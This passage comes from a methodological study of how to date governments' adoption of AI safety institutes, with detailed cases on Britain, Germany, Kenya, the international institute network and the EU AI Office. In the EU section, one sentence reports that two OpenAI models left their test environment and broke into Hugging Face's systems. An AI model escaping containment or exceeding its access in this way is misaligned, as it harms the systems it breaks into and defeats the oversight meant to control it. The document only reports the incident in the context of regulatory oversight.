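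A compromise is to count a country as adopting an institute once it has both a named head and at least one documented technical output, such as guidelines, a testing tool, research or an evaluation. For the United States this gives July 2024. The rule excludes an institute that has a director but hasn't produced anything, while one that keeps its test results secret can still qualify through its other output.

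For Britain, the same test leads back to the taskforce. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists 18 June 2023 among its dates for the taskforce's leadership. On that day the government announced that the technology investor Ian Hogarth would chair it. The taskforce published its first progress report 81 days later. By then it had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies and added the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to its advisory board.

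If the taskforce and the institute are the same body, Britain had an operational institute by 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the institute's launch. There is a good case for treating them as one, because Hogarth led both and the institute took over the taskforce's staff and work. A stricter coder would date adoption to November 2023, when Britain first had a body with the name and the full remit. Under that rule, the institute was already operating on the day it launched.

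The coder has to treat predecessors the same way in every country. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre in May 2024, but the centre dates from June 2022. Always dating adoption from the predecessor's founding would make Singapore the first adopter, ten months ahead of the British taskforce, even though Singapore's government founded the centre for a different purpose. The coder should therefore date adoption from when the predecessor first met the minimum requirements for an institute. The British taskforce probably met them between June and September 2023, when it was assembling a team to evaluate advanced models.

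For Canada and South Korea, the November 2024 openings are the obvious candidates for the operational start date. An opening ceremony is reasonable evidence of a start, but it is weaker than evidence of work, and a government may schedule it around a minister's availability. A coder who uses the opening date should record it as an opening and keep looking for the institute's first output.

Australia's operational date is less certain. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, it planned for work to begin in early 2026. The institute now has a general manager, Kate Conroy, which would satisfy a rule based on leadership, but the coder needs the date she started. Until the dataset includes that date, the safest entry is a range from 25 November 2025 to the first dated evidence of the institute's work.

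Many diffusion studies count adoptions by calendar year, which can hide long gaps between announcement and opening and exaggerate short ones. In yearly data, Canada and South Korea are 2024 adopters by either event, although the two were about half a year apart. The United States moves from 2023 to 2024 if the coder uses its director's arrival, three months after the announcement, and Australia probably moves from 2025 to 2026 after a similarly short delay. Monthly or daily data avoid this problem and take little extra work with so few adopters.

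### Germany, where the dates separate

Germany's government signed the Seoul statement on 21 May 2024 but created no institute for the next two years. Bitkom (2026), an association of German digital companies, said in June 2026 that the government had still not fulfilled the pledge it made at Seoul. This description helps a coder who is unsure how to treat the signature, because it distinguishes making the pledge from fulfilling it.

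Germany's National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026, and the government announced the decision that day, according to dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026). Because the decision and the first specific public commitment came on the same day, the announcement and legal-creation rules can both give 8 June as the adoption date.

News reports over the following hours described the event differently. The German news agency dpa wrote that Germany "is setting up" an institute. Die Zeit's headline, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published shortly after midnight, used the German verb for "founds". A coder working from headlines might therefore record the institute as already founded from one source and as planned from the other. The date should be taken from the official decision.

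Pralle and colleagues read the decision as referring mainly to the cybersecurity problems that advanced models raise for Germany. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. It intended to start with a virtual institution split between the two agencies behind the nucleus. The Federal Office for Information Security would cover security, and the Federal Network Agency, which also enforces parts of the EU's AI Act in Germany, would cover safety.

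The ministry spokesperson who reportedly confirmed in early August that the nucleus was at work also mentioned exchanges with the British and French institutes and with the EU's AI Office. This is the earliest evidence of activity, but it is second-hand, gives no exact day, and describes meetings rather than tests. The coder also cannot date the start from the first new hires, because the people involved already worked for the two agencies.

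dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), a report from the agency's financial news service on the day of the formal announcement, 31 August, has the institute starting work in Berlin without a photo call or much ceremony. Invest in Berlin, a site that promotes the city to businesses, wrote of an institute that had "officially opened its doors". It took its information from the federal government, so it repeats the official account and does not confirm it independently.

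Germany has two possible dates for the start of operations. The date is early August at the latest if the first evidence of work is enough, or 31 August if the institute must be open under its own name and in its own location. The earlier date fits the operational rule better, because the rule dates adoption from when the body began to work, and the formal opening did not change who was doing the work.

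Nobody has published the day the nucleus started, so the coder should enter a range from 8 June, when the council approved the institute, to the date of the spokesperson's confirmation. Statisticians call such a date interval-censored, and standard methods can use it without guessing the exact day. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that a jurisdiction has not adopted by time *t*. If adoption fell after time *L* and no later than time *R*, the case contributes *S*(*L*) − *S*(*R*) to the model's likelihood, which is the probability that adoption happened in that interval.

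There is still no permanent legal form. Bitkom wants a statutory basis. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the German agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND pay above the usual public-sector rates where there are compelling reasons, and carry over part of its budget from year to year. Pralle and colleagues stress that parliament would have to grant these freedoms, because the company form would not bring them by itself.

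If Germany sets up its institute as a company with its own law, the coder will face still more legal dates, because the two can come at different times. The government founded SPRIND in 2019, for example, but the law that governs it dates from 2023. A strict legal-creation rule would have to specify in advance which of the two events counts.

The Bundestag notice *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), which the German parliament's news service published on 27 October, summarises a government answer on the institute's future. The government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and intended to build it up step by step.

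| Date | Event | Days after the Seoul signature | When a coder would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Germany signs the Seoul statement | 0 | Announcement rule, if a general commitment is enough |
| 8 June 2026 | The National Security Council approves the institute and the government says so | 748 | Announcement rule; legal-creation rule, if a government decision is enough |
| Early August 2026 | A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirms that the nucleus is working | about 805 | Operational rule, if existing agency staff count |
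| 31 August 2026 | The government formally announces the institute, which opens in Berlin | 832 | Operational rule, if the institute must be open under its own name |
| No date by 27 October 2026 | Permanent legal form | – | Legal-creation rule, if it requires a statute or a separate legal body |

*Own compilation and calculation.*

The dates from June to August 2026 are within twelve weeks of each other, so the choice among them will rarely change a finding. Counting the Seoul signature makes Germany's adoption date more than two years earlier, and requiring a permanent legal form removes Germany from the list of adopters. A coder with limited time should decide on those two rules first.

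Dating adoption by an institute's first completed evaluation would be stricter than any rule in the table. Coders could look for the kind of work Bitkom proposed for Germany's institute, such as systematic tests of current and forthcoming models under controlled conditions, with reproducible results that the government can use in its decisions, and regular situation reports for ministries. Some of those reports may be confidential, so the public record could understate how much the institute does. None of the accounts of its opening mentions a completed evaluation, so Germany should stay in the risk set for now under this rule.

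The German case also shows that a source's publication date can mislead coders. Pralle and colleagues first published their report online on 19 August 2026, but it describes the announcement of 31 August because they revised the page in October. Wählisch's article of 3 September, by contrast, describes four cities as still competing to host the institute, although the government had announced Berlin three days earlier. The location for the institute's second phase remains open, so the competition may resume, but the article is not good evidence of the position on the day it appeared. For each date, the codebook should ask for the official text, the day of publication and the day of any revision.

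### How the starting point changes a comparison

The CFG brief used dates for a different purpose, to measure how quickly the British, American and European bodies had found people to lead their research. The result depended on the start date, and the brief's main comparison counted from when each body announced its senior leadership.

- Britain: 81 days from the announcement of the taskforce's chair to the first progress report, by which time the taskforce had research leads.
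- United States: 74 days from the director's appointment, which CFG dates to 2 February 2024, to the hiring of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.
- European Union: more than 104 days from the launch of the AI Office, which still had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist.

On these figures, the AI Office was at least 30 days behind the American institute and at least 23 behind the British one. CFG called this starting point conservative and offered an alternative, counting from when each body was funded and announced. By CFG's count, this added 40 days to the gap with the United States and 80 to the gap with Britain.

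| Comparison | Clock starts with leadership | Clock starts with funding and announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office behind the US institute | at least 30 days | at least 70 days |
| AI Office behind the British taskforce | at least 23 days | at least 103 days |
| British taskforce compared with the US institute | 7 days slower | 33 days faster |

*Own calculation from CFG's figures, adding the further lags to the original gaps.*

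CFG was right that its main comparison was the cautious one for its argument about the AI Office, whose lag grows under the alternative. But the alternative also reverses the order of Britain and the United States, which the brief does not discuss. The order changes because counting from a leader's appointment leaves out the time a government needed to find one. Britain announced its taskforce on 24 April 2023 and named the chair 55 days later. In the United States, 93 days passed between the announcement of the institute and the date CFG gives for its director.

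Britain took 136 days, from 24 April 2023 to its progress report, and the United States took 167, from 1 November 2023 to Christiano's appointment. By exact dates, then, Britain was 31 days faster, close to the 33 days implied by CFG's rounded figures.

Small errors in the starting date matter at this scale. The Commerce Department announced the US institute's director on 7 February 2024, five days after the date in the brief. Using the later date would cut the American lag from 74 days to 69. CFG also gives two dates for the AI Office, 24 and 29 May 2024, and the later one would reduce its lag from 104 days to 99. Neither correction changes the ranking, but together they total ten days, more than the seven-day gap between Britain and the United States in the main comparison.

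The end point of the measured period also varies. It is a progress report for Britain, a single appointment for the United States, and the day of writing for the European Union, because its appointment had not yet happened. A fairer comparison would use the same event for all three, such as hiring the first head of safety research.

The table column headed "Executive Leader Appointments" in the same brief is a poor source of adoption dates because it mixes different events. The first British date, 24 April 2023, is when the taskforce was announced, and Singapore's, 1 June 2022, goes back to the founding of the Digital Trust Centre. Using the column for adoption dates would put Singapore first and place the United States and Japan two days apart in February 2024, although the American government had announced its institute three months earlier.

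## Using membership of the international network as the adoption date

Dating each institute separately takes a lot of searching, so a coder may prefer to use an existing list. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes publishes its members' names, and all the members joined at its first meeting. Under the membership rule, a coder can record ten adoptions from one document, all dated 21 November 2024. Two coders working independently would produce identical datasets, but their agreement would not show that the ten jurisdictions had institutes.

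### From eleven signatories to ten members

The membership list began with the Seoul statement of 21 May 2024, which the UK government published with the names of its eleven signatories. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network's launch at the Seoul summit.

In September Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, announced the first meeting. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) lists the ten initial members, including Kenya but not Germany or Italy. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had been potential members until then. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the two countries would take part only through the EU.

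Italy signed the network's founding document but did not become a member in its own right. A coder could count the EU's seat as membership for every EU country, but this would add 26 adopters on the same day, since only France has its own seat.

The members met in San Francisco in November. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet dated 20 November, names the United States as the first chair. The joint mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), dates the launch to 21 November. Using Raimondo's May announcement as the launch would move every adoption date 184 days earlier. It would also change the list of adopters, because the May list included Germany and Italy but not Kenya.

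The members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025 and then announced a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom took on the role of coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* followed on 9 December, so datasets may use either date.

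The British AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in February 2026 and again that July, after a meeting in Seoul, in its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

| Date | Event | Jurisdictions listed | Change from the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul statement | 11 | – |
| September 2024 | US government names the initial members | 10 | Kenya added; Germany and Italy removed |
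| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting, San Francisco | 10 | none |
| 8–9 December 2025 | Announcement of the new name | 10 | none |
| February 2026 | Statement on evaluation | 10 | none |
| July 2026 | Meeting in Seoul | 10 | none |

*Own compilation.*

The network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "institutes", so joining today would be weaker evidence that a country has an AI safety institute than joining in 2024 was.

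### Membership as recognition by peers

A reasonable argument for the membership rule is that officials who run an institute may be better than an outside coder at judging whether another country has a counterpart. They work with the counterpart's staff and can ask about activities that no public document describes. If they accept a body as a partner, a researcher might rely on their judgement.

The founding documents also allow for different kinds of bodies. In the mission statement, the members described themselves as institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The Seoul Declaration, a broader text, supports institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, including supervisory bodies. The members' institutes sit in a ministry, a standards agency, a university and a state research organisation, and a coder using the membership rule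 does not have to decide whether each of these counts.

The rule also works well when an institute changes its name. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025 and remained members. NIST (2026) reported that the renamed American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, which is good evidence that other governments still treated it as the American institute.

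Admission to the network doesn't show that a country has an institute unless the members checked that it had one before admitting it. Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and thought the network was better understood as a gathering of different bodies than as an organisation. CSIS suggested requiring new members to demonstrate a minimum of expertise and capacity.

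Adan and colleagues proposed three membership tiers. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body would be core members with voting rights. Countries whose government work on AI safety was still at an early stage would be associates, and observers could include other countries, companies and universities. Entry into the core tier would have been a much better adoption date than membership is now, but the published lists show all ten members on equal terms.

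### Members without an institute

Kenya and Australia both joined the network, although CSIS found in October 2024, a month before the network's first meeting, that neither had clearly stated whether it would create an institute.

Australia took part through existing bodies. The American fact sheet records a contribution of A$2.2 million a year from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but South Korea contributed to the same research through its safety institute programme. Australia announced its institute 369 days after the San Francisco launch, so the membership rule dates its adoption about a year too early.

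France is harder to classify. Two French research institutions announced a joint programme for evaluating AI models in May 2024, but CSIS noted that the government had not named it as the country's safety institute. The government created INESIA, the national institute, in January 2025. On the day of the launch, seven of the ten members had an institute or had officially announced one, counting the EU's AI Office, or eight if the French programme counts.

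Journalists and officials have described the network as if every member had an institute. TIME reported that it included AI safety institutes from nine countries, among them Kenya and Australia. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute likewise described the network as bringing together institutes in all ten jurisdictions. That same month, Kenya's government was consulting the public on a draft policy under which it would create an institute.

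### Kenya's unfinished plan

Kenya had no institute when it joined the network. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, an article from the government's news agency, reports that Philip Thigo, the special envoy for technology, represented the country in San Francisco. It mentions no Kenyan institute. A coder might argue that the envoy's office was one of the "government mandated offices" in the mission statement, but the members also called their institutes and offices "technical organisations", and diplomatic representation is not evidence of technical work.

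Nine months later, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office in Africa and proposed a single institute for the continent.

The Kenyan government has since moved towards a national AI safety institute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026), the ministry consulted on a draft AI policy from 21 July to 4 August 2026. Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, reported that the draft provides for a Kenya AI Safety Institute, which would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide deployment. Techpoint Africa lists its planned functions as testing models, red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses), benchmarking and tracking incidents.

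The draft names a specific body, which is one condition of the announcement rule. But the ministry was still asking for comments, so the government had not committed itself. Kenya should therefore remain a non-adopter until the government approves a final policy that still includes the institute. A coder who accepts drafts could use 21 July 2026, 20 months after the date given by the membership rule.

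The coder should also check the institute's final remit. The minimum requirement is that an institute cover advanced, general-purpose models, so a body that only assesses loan-approval software for bias would not meet it. The functions Techpoint Africa lists might meet it, depending on which models the institute tests.

Two other Kenyan initiatives are easy to confuse with the institute. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet created a standing committee on AI. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes the committee's job as steering the national strategy and coordinating policy across ministries. Parliament is also considering an AI bill that would establish an independent AI commissioner (EY, *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework*, 2026). The commissioner would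 be part of a regulatory system, and the bill's progress is a poor guide to the institute's progress.

That progress has stalled in any case. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that a Senate committee had advised against proceeding with the bill until the policy was ready. More than two years after joining the network, Kenya has a detailed proposal for an institute but has not established one.

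### Institutes outside the network

The membership rule also misses institutes in countries that have not joined the network. India announced an institute in January 2025 and Germany approved one in June 2026, but neither country appears on the July 2026 list. Germany intends to join.

The table compares network membership with whether an institute existed in July 2026, for the eleven Seoul signatories plus Kenya and India. An institute counts if the government had founded, designated or officially announced it.

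| | Network member | Not a member in its own right |
|---|---|---|
| **Institute** | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Germany, India |
| **No institute** | Kenya | Italy |

*Own coding. The European Union's place depends on counting its AI Office.*

Italy's place in the table is based on a lack of evidence. Only two of the published counts compared earlier include Italy, and both rely on its signature at Seoul.

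Nine of the ten members had an institute, so the membership rule produces one false positive, Kenya. The rule covers nine of the eleven institutes in the table (82%). Stanford HAI also lists an operational institute in Israel, which is not a member. Including Israel would lower the share to nine of twelve (75%).

At the network's launch, the main error was counting members that had no institute. France and Australia have since created theirs, and the main error is now missing countries that act outside the network, such as India and Germany. The membership list has not changed since 2024, so a coder who relies on it will record no new adoptions even if more governments create institutes.

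Some countries' absence from the network has more to do with diplomacy than with their institutions. Adan and colleagues thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, despite China's importance in advanced AI, and suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers or organisations as associates or observers. China might therefore remain outside the network even if it founded a state institute that met every minimum requirement. A researcher using the membership rule could then mistake political alignment for a cause of adoption, when it was a condition of joining the network.

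### What one shared date does to the data

Diffusion researchers test whether earlier adopters influenced later ones, so they need to know which governments acted first and what the others could have observed before deciding. The membership rule gives all ten members the same adoption date, which rules out any influence among them. Compared with the announcement rule, it dates Britain's adoption 392 days later and Australia's 369 days earlier, removing a gap of more than two years between them.

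A small calculation shows how misleading the result can be. The risk set is the eleven Seoul signatories and Kenya, followed by month from November 2023 to July 2026. For each month, *n* is the number of jurisdictions that had adopted before the month began. The hazard for each value of *n* is the number of adoptions divided by the number of jurisdiction-months at risk. Each jurisdiction contributes one jurisdiction-month for every month observed until it adopts.

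- From November 2023 to November 2024, *n* is 0. Twelve jurisdictions are at risk for 13 months, which makes 156 jurisdiction-months. Ten adopt, so the monthly hazard is 10/156, or 6.4%.
- From December 2024 to July 2026, *n* is 10. Only Germany and Italy are still at risk, for 20 months each, which makes 40 jurisdiction-months. Neither joins, so the hazard is 0.

Read literally, these figures mean that governments stopped creating institutes once others had them. Germany created one during the second period, but it does not count under this rule because Germany did not join the network. More complex statistics would not help, since every recorded adoption happened when *n* was 0. Using the date of the Seoul signatures would cause the same problem six months earlier.

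### Membership as a possible cause

Membership might itself lead a government to create an institute. Officials who attend meetings can learn how other institutes work, and a government may find it awkward to keep sending an envoy when its peers send technical staff. Consistent with this, Australia joined a year before announcing its institute, and Kenya joined 20 months before publishing its draft plan.

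A researcher cannot test whether network membership is related to adoption if adoption is defined as joining the network. Every member would then adopt on the day it joined, so the association would be perfect by definition. The test requires a separate adoption date for each institute, with membership recorded as another variable.

Even if adoption and membership are dated separately, having an institute may lead to membership rather than the reverse. Most of the initial members already had an institute or had announced one, which may be why they were included. France had its evaluation programme six months before the network launched, and in October 2024 CSIS was already suggesting that the French government might name an official institute at the Paris summit. France would probably have set up its institute without the network.

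The useful comparison is among the Seoul signatories and Kenya, excluding those that already had an official institute at the launch. Of the three members in this group (Australia, France and Kenya), two had created or announced an institute by July 2026, a rate of 67%. Germany and Italy were not members in their own right, and one of them had done so, a rate of 50%. A single decision by Italy or Kenya to create an institute would change the comparison substantially. Germany and Italy also had some contact with the network through the EU, so they are not a clean comparison group.

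## How to classify the EU AI Office

The European Union counts as having an AI safety institute only if the coder accepts its AI Office as one. The Office is a part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the AI Act. A coder who accepts it then has to decide whether to record the adopter as the EU as a single jurisdiction, all 27 member states, or nobody, because the dataset covers only countries.

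### Powers and structure

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* places the Office inside DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and makes it responsible for implementing and enforcing the AI Act. Its first listed task is to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models. The Office also investigates possible breaches, helps to draft guidance, runs the secretariat of a board of national representatives and promotes innovation. The decision does not mention an AI safety institute.

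The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over the companies that provide these models, and the Office exercises them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, matches them to the Act's articles:

- Article 91: demand documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it.
- Article 93: order a company to take corrective measures.
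- Article 101: impose fines.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Companies had to meet their obligations from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could use these powers only from 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Office shares enforcement of the AI Act with other authorities, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Araujo and colleagues therefore overstated the Office's role when they wrote in 2024 that it regulates the whole European AI market.

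The Commission announced the Office's internal structure on 29 May 2024, with five units, including one for safety. Eunews (2024) described that unit's job as identifying the systemic risks of very capable models and working out how to reduce and test for them. The European Commission's *European AI Office* now lists six units, including one for health, plus a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

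### Whether the Office is an AI safety institute

The 2024 CFG brief argues that the EU AI Office is not an AI safety institute. CFG calls the Office an outlier because, of the institutions compared, it alone had regulatory powers and it had the broadest scope. The Commission designed the Office to carry out the AI Act and gave it the role of safety institute only later, when governments announced the network of safety institutes. CFG adds that a body that enforces rules may find it harder to win AI companies' trust, and suggests leaving risk assessment to a new scientific institution.

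The EU AI Office's regulatory powers disqualify it only if the definition says an institute must have none. They are irrelevant under the three minimum requirements (a state body, a remit covering advanced general-purpose models, and testing). They may help with testing, because the Office can demand access to a model, while the British institute has to ask for it.

Germany's plans give CFG's view some support. According to Pralle and colleagues, the German government has described its institute as purely non-regulatory and separate from the AI Office's enforcement work. Interest groups wanted that separation so that developers would trust the institute and cooperate with it. The government evidently did not think the Office already filled the institute's role.

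The objection about scope is weaker because it compares a whole organisation with institutes that are part of larger ones. The American institute, for example, is part of NIST, whose work extends far beyond AI.

CFG is right that the Office's role came later, but the Commission had already assigned it the evaluation of models in January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit. Singapore's centre also received its role after its founding, and CFG does not exclude it for that reason. CFG's comparison table lists the EU alongside the other institutes, so a coder who relied on the table would classify the Office differently from one who relied on the text.

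Araujo and colleagues take a middle position and label the Office "contemporaneous to the first wave, but distinct". They find that it plays many of the same roles as an institute. It has an AI safety unit, treats evaluation as a core activity, works directly with other institutes on technical questions, and represents the EU at their meetings. The first two findings are evidence about the Office's function. The other two show that institutes accept it as a partner, which is weaker evidence for the same reasons that network membership is.

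CSIS expected the Office's safety unit, with about 50 staff, to perform most of an institute's functions. The three sources largely agree on the facts but disagree on what counts as an institute, and more evidence about the Office cannot settle that disagreement.

### Staff and testing since 2024

Staffing is further evidence of whether the Office does an institute's work. The Office has since filled both posts that CFG found vacant in 2024. The safety unit had no head for about 18 months before the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, which Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 19 December 2025. Euronews (2025) quoted the advertisement for the other post, a lead scientific adviser who would focus particularly on testing general-purpose models with the safety unit. The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, to that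 post in July 2026.

The unit had recruited specialists in the meantime. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, as the unit's first member. Simon Möller joined from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. A coder who requires a director would therefore date the unit's start later than one who requires technical staff.

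Published staff numbers for 2026 conflict:

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Commission's web page | more than 125 in the whole Office |
| Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, in a reply to the European Parliament | more than 140 in the whole Office, over 40 of them in the safety unit |
| The Next Web, 28 July | 36 in the unit using the new powers |
| Associated Press, 31 July | 38 additional people |

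*Own compilation.*

The reply to Parliament reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) is the best source for the safety unit's size because it is official and names the unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure. The figure of 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) is harder to interpret, since it could be new recruits or the existing unit under a new description.

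Even the lowest staffing figure for the unit is above the 20 to 30 people that CSIS found at the more established institutes in October 2024. Enforcement may need many more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The evidence that the Office tests models is weaker than the evidence that it has staff. From August 2025 the Office received information from the developers of the most advanced models and discussed with them how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these technical compliance dialogues as the Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for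 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

Reading a company's documents is different from testing its model, and the Commission has not named a completed evaluation in its accounts of this work. A coder should still check the network's joint projects before concluding there has been none. The Office also seems to have depended on what companies chose to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As 高 reports, Brando Benifei, who handled the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

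Other EU bodies do test models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the JRC, the Commission's Joint Research Centre, were testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc (*ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, 9 October 2026). Testing open-weight models doesn't require the AI Act's powers, because anyone can download them. Anthropic had also offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

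The EU qualifies by 9 October 2026 at the latest under the functional-equivalence rule, which accepts any public body. Under a rule tied to the AI Office, it qualifies only if there is evidence that the Office ran or commissioned a test. The Office may have done so, because its founding decision directs it to work with other Commission services on testing, but the codebook should not count that instruction as a completed test.

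### Coding the safety unit instead

A coder can avoid part of the dispute by treating the safety unit as the institute and the AI Office as its host. This matches how coders treat other countries. The British institute is a directorate of a ministry, and coders count only the directorate as the institute.

The unit is governmental and technical, and it focuses on the risks of advanced models, so the objection about broad scope no longer applies. The objection about regulation is weaker but still applies, because the unit's findings can lead to a fine.

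This solution has drawbacks. The founding decision does not divide the Office into units, so the safety unit has no date of legal creation of its own, and the Commission can reorganise it without a new law. The network seat belongs to the EU, which the Office as a whole represents. The coder must also accept similar teams inside national regulators. In Germany, that would mean checking whether the Federal Network Agency had a team testing advanced models before the government approved an institute.

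The most useful entry lists the safety unit as the candidate body and the Office as its host, and records regulatory powers in a separate column. Researchers who think an institute cannot be a regulator can then exclude the EU by filtering on that column. The dataset should also have a column for documented tests, which would still be empty for the unit, based on the Commission's accounts.

### Candidate dates

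The Office's history offers at least eight dates, spread over more than two and a half years.

| Date | Event | Days after the decision | When a coder would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission adopts the founding decision | 0 | Legal-creation rule, by adoption |
| 21 February 2024 | The decision enters into force | 28 | Legal-creation rule, by legal effect |
| 29 May 2024 | The Commission announces the structure | 126 | Announcement rule, for the safety unit |
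| 16 June 2024 | The new structure takes effect | 144 | Operational rule, if an organised office is enough |
| 19 December 2025 | MLex reports a head of AI safety | 695 | Operational rule, if the unit needs a head |
| 30 July 2026 | The Commission announces the lead scientific adviser | 918 | Operational rule, if scientific leadership must be complete |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 921 | Date of regulatory powers, recorded separately |
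| 24 August 2026 | First formal requests for information | 943 | First documented use of those powers |

*Own compilation and calculation.*

Existing databases give different legal dates for the office. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted European Commission Decision on the Establishment of the European AI Office* uses 24 January 2024. AGORA's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*, an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, uses 21 February. Each date is correct for the event it records. Japan's institute dates from February 2024, so the EU is an earlier adopter than Japan by the first date and probably a later one by the second.

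The date the decision entered into force is the better choice for the legal-creation rule, since the Office did not legally exist until then. The coder should take the date from the decision, not from the history of the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues place the Office's launch after the Act's enactment, but the Commission brought the decision into force early so that preparations could start before the Act was adopted.

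The June date has the weakest source. Swipe Insight's *EU AI Office Structure Revealed* (2024), a short news item, gives 16 June as the start of the new structure. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) is consistent with that date, reporting on 17 June that Lucilla Sioli was taking over as head and that only the safety and scientific posts remained vacant.

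The start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 is a poor adoption date for the EU. Other institutes don't have enforcement powers, so using it would hold the EU to a requirement that no other adopter has to meet. It also falls a year after the Office began dealing with developers.

### One adopter, 27 adopters or none

The next table shows three ways to treat the EU if the coder accepts the Office as an institute and dates it to 21 February 2024. Each starts from the eleven jurisdictions that the previous section counted as having an institute in July 2026.

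| Treatment | Total adopters | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU out | 10 | January 2025 | 8 June 2026 | not an adopter |
| Count the EU as one jurisdiction | 11 | January 2025, separately from the EU | 8 June 2026, separately from the EU | not an adopter |
| Credit all 27 member states | 35 | 21 February 2024 | 21 February 2024 | 21 February 2024 |

*Own calculation. French and German dates follow the creation of their national institutes.*

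Leaving the EU out makes the units comparable, because each is then a country whose government could create an institute, and the EU's unusual powers don't affect the analysis. But it also omits the AI Office, which cooperates with the national institutes and may have influenced them. The codebook should record whether the EU was excluded because the Office did not meet the definition of an institute or because the EU is not a country. Otherwise a later researcher who wants to reverse one of those decisions won't know whether it was the reason for the exclusion.

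Counting the EU as one jurisdiction keeps the Office in the data but creates some overlap, because French territory falls under two adopters, the EU and France. This is not double counting in a study of government decisions, since the EU and France each decided to create a body. They also have separate seats in the network. But a study that added up the population or the number of companies covered by an institute would count those in France twice.

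The European Commission created the EU AI Office by its own decision and staffed it partly by moving its own officials. Counting the Office as 27 national adoptions turns that one decision into 27 observations, which make up 77% of all the adopters in the table. There is a reasonable argument for crediting all 27 member states, since the Office's powers over general-purpose models apply across the EU, and doing so would suit a study of the AI Act itself, which binds every member state.

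Coding the EU AI Office as an adoption by every member state also loses information about national decisions. France is coded as adopting 11 months before it created its national institute, and Germany 838 days before its National Security Council approved one. Both countries leave the risk set in February 2024, so the dataset cannot record these later decisions. Italy and 24 other member states are coded as adopters although the table's starting list contains no national institute for any of them.

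Germany's institute can be a first adoption or a second layer, depending on what the researcher wants to explain. Germany first came under a public body responsible for evaluating advanced models in 2024, so for a researcher studying that coverage, the German institute adds a second layer. Researchers who study diffusion normally want to explain when a government chose to have an institute, so they should record a first adoption in June 2026.

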